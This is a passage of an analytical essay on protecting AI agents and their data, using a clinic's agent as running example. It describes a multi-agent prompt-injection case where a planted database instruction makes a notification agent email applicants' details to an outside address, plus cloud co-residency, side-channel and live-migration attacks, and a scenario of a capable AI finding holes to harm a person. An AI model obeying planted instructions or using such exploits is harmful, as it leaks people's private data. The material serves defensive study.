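CaMeL protects one agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents that each run CaMeL can still be unsafe together. In their test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinator's interpreter treated the summary as untrusted data, but the notification agent received it inside a message from its user, so its planning model treated it as a trusted instruction. The notification agent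 also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They proved that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents where some tool returns untrusted data. In the example, A could put text from B's note into a message to the booking agent, which would then follow B's instruction as if it came from A.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. The receiving agent's planner receives an instruction that isn't allowed to depend on any tool's output. Everything else travels as labelled variables that the planner can't read. In the AgentDojo tests, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completed work by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the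 two strongest models. The tests didn't include rules about who may read what, so they measure protection against hijacking but not against leaks. The booking agent's owner would also have to adopt the system, because A can't enforce it alone.

Labels can get lost inside an agent too. Suppose A requests an urgent appointment if a test result is abnormal and a routine one otherwise. The message contains none of the record, but the booking agent can infer the result from it. FIDES doesn't try to stop such implicit flows, because blocking them all would forbid almost any outside action after the agent reads something secret. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some implicit flows. They also found a leak in how CaMeL retries a failed program, because the pattern of failures can reveal information about the data.

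An agent that saves a file and reads it a week later needs the file's label to last as long as the file. *Flowsh* (2026) provides this for agents that run commands. It tracks which files and network data each command used, checks the results before saving them, and keeps the labels on files between sessions. Agents like B, which mostly run code, would need something like this.

### False statements and untrusted requests

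A label records where text came from, not whether it is true. If the clinic's own laboratory sends an incorrect kidney result, A can put it in a letter without breaking any rule. A can do the same with a false appointment date from a booking agent that the clinic trusts but an intruder has taken over.

Untrusted text can also distort content that the rules allow. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the separate model write an empty summary. At the clinic, text planted in an outside doctor's letter might make the summary omit an allergy, and A would still send that summary to the right person. The clinic could require every part of a letter to come from trusted sources, but then A couldn't summarise outside letters.

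Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks these tasks by design. Similarly, the doctor might tell A to carry out the requests in a hospital's discharge letter, such as booking a blood test and changing a prescription. An attacker might plant the same requests, so the labels can't distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones.

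The software then has to refuse or ask the doctor. Prudentia lets a user endorse a whole document, so a letter with ten requests needs one approval instead of ten. But the approval makes everything in the letter trusted, including any sentence the doctor overlooked.

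## Moving away from danger: robots, servers and agents

All the protections described so far leave A and B on the same server and are meant to limit what each can do to the other. A robot can often deal with a threat more simply, by moving away from it.

*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) treats moving away and having a barrier as two ways to get "causal distance", which an agent has if it controls how it and its surroundings affect each other. Being a thousand miles from anyone with a gun helps with this. A bacterium's membrane also helps, by letting in food and keeping out many toxins that are right next to it. An agent that can't get physical distance has to rely on a membrane. For computers, Lakin suggests a membrane of restricted privileges and encryption that checks incoming data and signs outgoing data.

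Lakin's follow-up, *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), uses the example of a sword that stabs a cat. For this to happen, there has to be a sword, it has to reach the cat, and the cat has to fail to defend itself. Distance keeps the sword from reaching the cat, and thicker skin protects the cat if it does. In a datacenter, the operator puts A and B on one server without asking the clinic, so A depends mostly on its equivalent of skin, the barrier around its memory and data.

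### Measuring a boundary

Lakin's essays build on work by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes Critch's informal definition of a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. The examples range from a cell membrane to a network firewall.

Critch's formal version divides the world at each time step t into four parts. For the clinic's agent, they would be:

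- Vₜ, the "viscera": the programs and data inside the agent's virtual machine
- Aₜ, the active boundary: the requests and letters the agent is sending (this A is Critch's symbol for actions, not agent A)
- Pₜ, the passive boundary: the messages and replies it is receiving
- Eₜ, the environment: everything else, including B and the operator

The boundary should be an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that anyone who knows the blanket's variables learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. "Directed" means that influence leaves through Aₜ and enters through Pₜ. Two quantities measure how much gets around the boundary:

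Infil(ϕ) := Aggₜ≥₀ Mut_{W^ω∼ϕ}((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfil(ϕ) := Aggₜ≥₀ Mut_{W^ω∼ϕ}((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Mut(X; Y | Z) is mutual information, the number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about X from Y. W^ω is a complete history of the world, and ϕ is the probability distribution over such histories. Agg combines the time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

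Suppose B's owner uses the KVM flaw to replace one bit of A's memory with the result of a coin toss. The new bit can be predicted from the environment but not from A's own state or messages, so infiltration in that step is 1 bit. If B's owner copies a random 256-bit key from A's memory, exfiltration is 256 bits. The single changed bit adds almost nothing to an average over a million steps, even if it altered a dose, so the maximum over all steps is a better measure for security.

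The measure has two gaps that matter here. It ignores anything that travels through Pₜ or Aₜ, so a prompt injection that takes over A counts as zero infiltration, and a record that A then sends out counts as zero exfiltration. It also depends on ϕ, which describes only what is likely to happen, so an operator who could copy A's memory at any moment but never does adds nothing to exfiltration. The clinic cares about that power even before anyone uses it. Noninterference, the older standard used in the seL4 proofs, handles this better because it covers everything a program might do.

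Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that Markov blankets can't follow an agent that moves. Suppose the variables describe small regions of space, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it sees. A fixed set of regions around the grasshopper will either miss one of the hops or include a lot besides the grasshopper. Other researchers replied that the variables needn't be fixed regions, since "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a usable variable wherever the skin is. Demski largely accepted this, but noted that such variables may not fit into the cause-and-effect diagram Critch needs to tell actions from perceptions.

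In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Lakin records Demski's view that no existing framework solves this problem, though Demski saw no basic reason why one couldn't. Three other researchers told Lakin that they disagreed with the criticism. The problem seems smaller for software than for grasshoppers. A's data also moves when the hypervisor shifts it to another frame of memory, but the hypervisor keeps a table of where everything is, so "the contents of A's frame 9" has an exact meaning wherever those contents are stored.

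### What a robot gains by moving

Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020) built a drone that dodges thrown objects. Its cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, so the drone can detect an object and work out how to avoid it in 3.5 milliseconds. It avoided objects approaching at up to 10 metres per second, indoors and outdoors, using only its own sensors and computer.

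The drone succeeds because it gets a warning. If it sees an object at distance d approaching at speed v, and takes time L to react, it has d/v − L left to move out of the way. To move sideways by s in that time, it needs an acceleration of

a = 2s / (d/v − L)².

A drone that sees a ball 2 metres away, approaching at 10 metres per second, needs to accelerate at about 16 m/s², or 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity, to move 30 cm sideways in time. If it sees the ball at 1 metre, it needs about 64 m/s², which is probably too much for most drones.

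Moving away doesn't protect the same drone from an attack on its control software over the internet. The drone carries its radio with it, and distance doesn't make a malicious packet less harmful. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so an extra 1,000 km delays the attack by only about 5 milliseconds. The drone would have to disconnect to escape, but then it couldn't receive its owner's commands.

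| | Drone and a thrown ball | Drone and a network attack | Agent A and agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before contact | A fraction of a second | Often none | Often none, even afterwards |
| Effect of distance | The ball takes longer and may miss | A few milliseconds' delay | Depends on which hardware they share |
| Power to leave | Its own motors | It can disconnect | Only the operator or the clinic can move it |
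| Recovery | Repairs and spare parts | Reinstall the software | Restore a copy, but leaked data stays leaked |

Inside a server, the distance between two programs matters, but it depends on how many components they share rather than on metres. In the tests on separate GPUs, the timing signal almost vanished when the spy and victim used different memory controllers.

### How easily a stranger becomes a neighbour

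Most attacks through shared hardware require co-residency, meaning that the attacker's program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's. A large cloud has tens of thousands of machines, so if B were placed at random, it would probably not land on A's machine.

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that on Amazon's EC2, an attacker with only an ordinary customer's rights and a few dollars could in some cases get a 40% chance of sharing a chosen target's server. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) tested three popular clouds with newer methods and concluded that they too might be vulnerable.

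Providers responded, and by the time *Catch Me if You Can* (Atya, Qian and colleagues, 2019) was published, the original way of locating a target on EC2 no longer worked. But the paper reported new timing tests that could determine with about 86% accuracy whether two machines shared a server.

The most recent measurement concerns Azure Functions, a Microsoft service that runs customers' code on demand. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) played both attacker and victim from separate accounts. The attacker's programs reached at least one of the victim's machines in all five trials, and the whole study of the service cost under $25. Five successes are consistent with a true rate of about 55%, but at that cost an attacker could try several times. The result contradicts the assumption that customers can't influence which strangers they share a machine with.

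Shao and colleagues got a place next to the victim but did not obtain any of its data. They also confirmed the match by running their own code in the victim's account, which a real attacker couldn't do. Microsoft declined to call the result a vulnerability because it already has defences against side channels. That is reasonable, but the flaws in AMD's Turin processors went unrecognised for more than a year, so a provider can't be sure its defences cover everything a neighbour could try.

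Operators could make co-residency harder by changing where they place programs. Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip, which puts a customer's program on a machine that customer already uses if there is room. Otherwise it picks the machine with the fewest different customers. In simulations with 100 machines, ten attacking accounts reached the victim 11.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% under a scheduler modelled on Google Cloud Run's. With 50 accounts, the figures were 30.6% and 100%. On a busy cluster, Double-Dip started programs almost as quickly as the other scheduler.

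### Paying for distance

A customer who wants certainty can rent a dedicated host, a physical machine with no other customers on it. Shao and colleagues compared prices for a service that handles 30 million requests a year, each using one processor core for a fifth of a second.

| Provider | Shared, per month | Cheapest dedicated host, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $17.18 | $323.28 | 19 |
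| Azure | $33.30 | $444.03 | 13 |

Most of the difference pays for idle hardware. The requests take 6 million seconds of work a year, enough to keep a single core busy 19% of the time, and the AWS host has room for 16 small virtual machines. But the extra $306 a month on AWS is small compared with the cost of leaking a clinic's records. If A's needs are similar, a dedicated host looks worth the money.

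Moving agent A away from agent B means they no longer share a processor, caches or memory. Both still use the same model server, and the move has no effect on the operator.

Running the agents in separate availability zones is another option. Cloud providers divide each region into these zones, which have their own power and network connections, and Ristenpart and colleagues found evidence that EC2's zones use separate physical machines. Two programs in different zones therefore can't share a server. But the clinic chooses only A's zone, and B's owner can choose the same one. Ristenpart and colleagues wanted providers to tell customers about the risk and give them some control over placement, and a dedicated host is the closest option providers sell.

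A second site is more useful for backups, because a fire or a stolen disk at one site won't affect the other. It also gives intruders another place to look for the clinic's data.

### Moving a virtual machine

If the clinic can't afford to keep other customers off A's server, the operator could at least keep changing which customers share it. Live migration copies a running virtual machine's memory to another host and continues running it there after only a short pause. Operators developed it for maintenance, but it can also limit how long any two customers share a server.

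Moon, Sekar and Reiter designed such a service in *Nomad* (2015). They divide time into fixed periods called epochs, and assume that a hostile neighbour learns K bits about its victim in each epoch they share a machine and can combine what it learns at different times. If A and a hostile B share a machine in the first and third epochs, B's owner has 2K bits about A. The total grows faster if the victim runs several copies with the same data and the attacker rents several virtual machines. In one example with two victim virtual machines and three attacking ones, the worst leak after three epochs is 2K bits if the victims hold different data and the attackers don't cooperate, and 6K bits if the victims hold the same data and the attackers cooperate.

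Nomad only counts leaks within a recent window of Δ epochs, each of length D. In the simplest case, the defence works if

Δ × D ≤ P,

where P is the time the attack needs or the time until the customer changes the secret, whichever is shorter. One known attack took 6 hours to extract a 457-bit key. Moon and colleagues therefore suggest ten epochs of 30 minutes, a window of 5 hours. Even a neighbour that stayed for the whole window would not get the full key.

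A move ends a leak even if the operator doesn't know how the attack works, whether the leak is through a cache, a memory bus or a component nobody has suspected yet. The main difficulty is speed. Other attacks extracted keys in two or three minutes, and Moon and colleagues estimate that stopping those would take 30-second epochs, which would slow customers' programs. No practical schedule would stop the covert channel between GPU partitions, which can send a key in a fraction of a second.

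Working out the moves is also hard. An exact method took more than a day for 40 machines, so Nomad uses an approximate one on groups of about 1,500. Nomad also assumes that separate customer accounts don't work together, because opening an account requires something like a verified credit card. That assumption looks weak against a determined attacker.

Atya and colleagues accounted for the time an attacker needs to find the victim again after each move, which lets the victim move less often. In tests on their own small cloud, an attacker shared a machine with its victim only about 1% of the time. They reported a few megabytes of traffic and a few seconds of downtime a day for each machine they moved. The traffic figure looks low for an agent like A, since live migration normally copies all of a machine's memory at least once.

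At the rate of the 6-hour attack, about 1.27 bits a minute, sharing a machine 1% of the time would leak 18 bits a day. Leaking the whole 457-bit key would take 25 days, so changing it every week would keep it safe. A random eight-digit patient number has only 26.6 bits, and an attacker who could extract it at the same rate would need only a day and a half. The clinic can't change a patient's diagnosis every week, so bits that leaked last year are still useful to an attacker. Migration is therefore a much better defence for keys than for medical records.

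Moving too often can also backfire. Atya and colleagues found that a victim may return to a machine where the attacker has stayed and waited. Moon and colleagues warn that each move might put the victim on a host whose hypervisor an intruder already controls. If one host in a thousand is compromised in this way and A moves to a random host every 30 minutes, A has a 4.7% chance (1 − 0.999^48) of landing on a compromised host in the first day and about a 76% chance in a month. Anwar, Atia and Guirguis treat the timing as a game in which the provider chooses when to move a machine and the attacker chooses how aggressively to attack. Moving more often makes sense against slow attacks but increases the risk if the attacker needs only brief contact.

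### What migration depends on

A doesn't control any of this. Atya and colleagues had to build their own cloud because customers couldn't trigger live migration on commercial ones. The clinic can usually shut A down and restart it, perhaps on another host, but A loses whatever it hadn't saved, and the operator still picks the host. If the clinic distrusts the operator itself, moving A between that operator's machines doesn't help, and the clinic would have to take A's files and keys to another company.

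A virtual machine is also vulnerable while it moves. The host has to export the machine's memory, send it and rebuild it elsewhere, and if the virtual machine is confidential, the host must do this without seeing the contents. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Google's researchers reviewed Intel's method and found a flaw, CVE-2025-30513, that defeated the protection completely.

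The attacker needed control of the host's software. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the host could change a machine's settings while Intel's trusted module was importing them. The module checked the settings, then used them later without checking that they were still the same. An attacker could use that gap to turn a machine that permitted migration into one that permitted debugging, and then read all of its decrypted state. Because the host controls when migration happens, the attacker could wait until A had loaded its records and keys.

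Intel (2026) rated the flaw as high severity and released firmware updates in February. The clinic's key service could reject reports from older versions. It could also refuse to release A's key to any machine that permits migration, since the flaw affected only those machines. A would then have to stop whenever the operator serviced its host.

Even a perfect move can't undo a leak. A drone stops getting hotter when it flies away from a fire, but if B's owner copied a patient's record on Monday, the copy will still exist after A moves on Tuesday.

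### What software can do that a robot can't

Software can recover from some kinds of damage far more easily than a robot. The clinic can keep a copy of A and start it on another machine within minutes, whereas a crushed robot needs a new body. But the clinic has to know when the trouble began, because a copy from after that time may contain a poisoned note or an altered allergy list. An older copy will lack recent changes to patients' records. It will also have the same security flaw, which the clinic has to fix before A goes back to work.

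The clinic can also replace a stolen database credential, which makes the thief's copy useless without anyone having to find it.

Encryption is the biggest advantage. *Protecting agent boundaries* points out that software encryption can be as strong as one likes. A commenter on it contrasts this with physical armour, which a maker can certify only up to a certain force of impact. Switching from AES-128 to AES-256 raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, so encrypting takes about 40% more work, but an attacker has 2^128 times as many keys to try. No armour gets that much stronger with 40% more material. Lakin adds that better encryption doesn't make its owner better at attacking others, whereas better physical defences often do.

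A cipher is equally strong wherever the server is, but someone with physical access to A's server may be able to extract the key. The clinic therefore still has to care about A's location, though more for A's running memory than for its stored files.

### A more capable neighbour

All of this assumes that people can foresee roughly what a hostile neighbour will try. A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* argues that this assumption fails against a sufficiently capable AI. If such an AI aims to harm a man called Steve, it can find holes in his membrane that humans can't, so closing every hole that humans can find protects him very little. The commenter concludes that the only dependable protection is to ensure that the AI never aims to harm him.

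The commenter also points out that the AI could harm Steve without touching his membrane, for example by hurting others he cares about and not telling him. Similarly, B's owner could get the patient's diagnosis from the hospital that made it, without touching A. A reply in the same discussion concedes that harmful persuasion is a weak point for boundaries because it arrives through the ordinary senses. A prompt injection arrives through A's ordinary inputs in much the same way.

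The KVM flaw and the leak from Vercel's hosts support the worry about undiscovered holes, especially since an AI model did much of the work of finding the Vercel leak. But defenders have AI models too, and Google's reviewers used Gemini to analyse Intel's code.

A rough calculation shows how thorough the defenders have to be. Suppose the shared software has N holes, the defenders find and fix each with probability d, and an attacker finds each remaining hole with probability a. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one hole with probability

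1 − (1 − (1 − d)a)^N.

With 100 holes, d = 0.99 and a = 0.5, the result is 39%. Raising d to 0.999 lowers it to 4.9%. Shrinking the software until it has only ten holes, with d still at 0.99, has the same effect and is probably easier. The true odds are likely to be worse, because the holes that defenders miss are the ones that a more capable attacker has an advantage in finding.

The commenter's argument is strong against a defence that consists of patches, but weaker against one that doesn't depend on listing attacks. A proof that a hypervisor keeps its guests apart covers everything a guest could do, including things nobody has thought of. No attacker, however clever, can try every 256-bit key. And if A and B share no cache, B can't learn anything about A through one.

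Each of these still depends on an assumption that a capable attacker could try to get around. The memory chips may not behave as the proof assumes, as Rowhammer showed. The cipher may have a mathematical weakness, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced. A may be on a separate host but still share a model server.

The clinic can't use the commenter's remedy because it can't choose what B's owner wants B to do. For its most sensitive work, the practical course is to share as little as possible with strangers. The clinic would first run that work on its own processor and then, if it can pay for the GPUs, on its own model server too.
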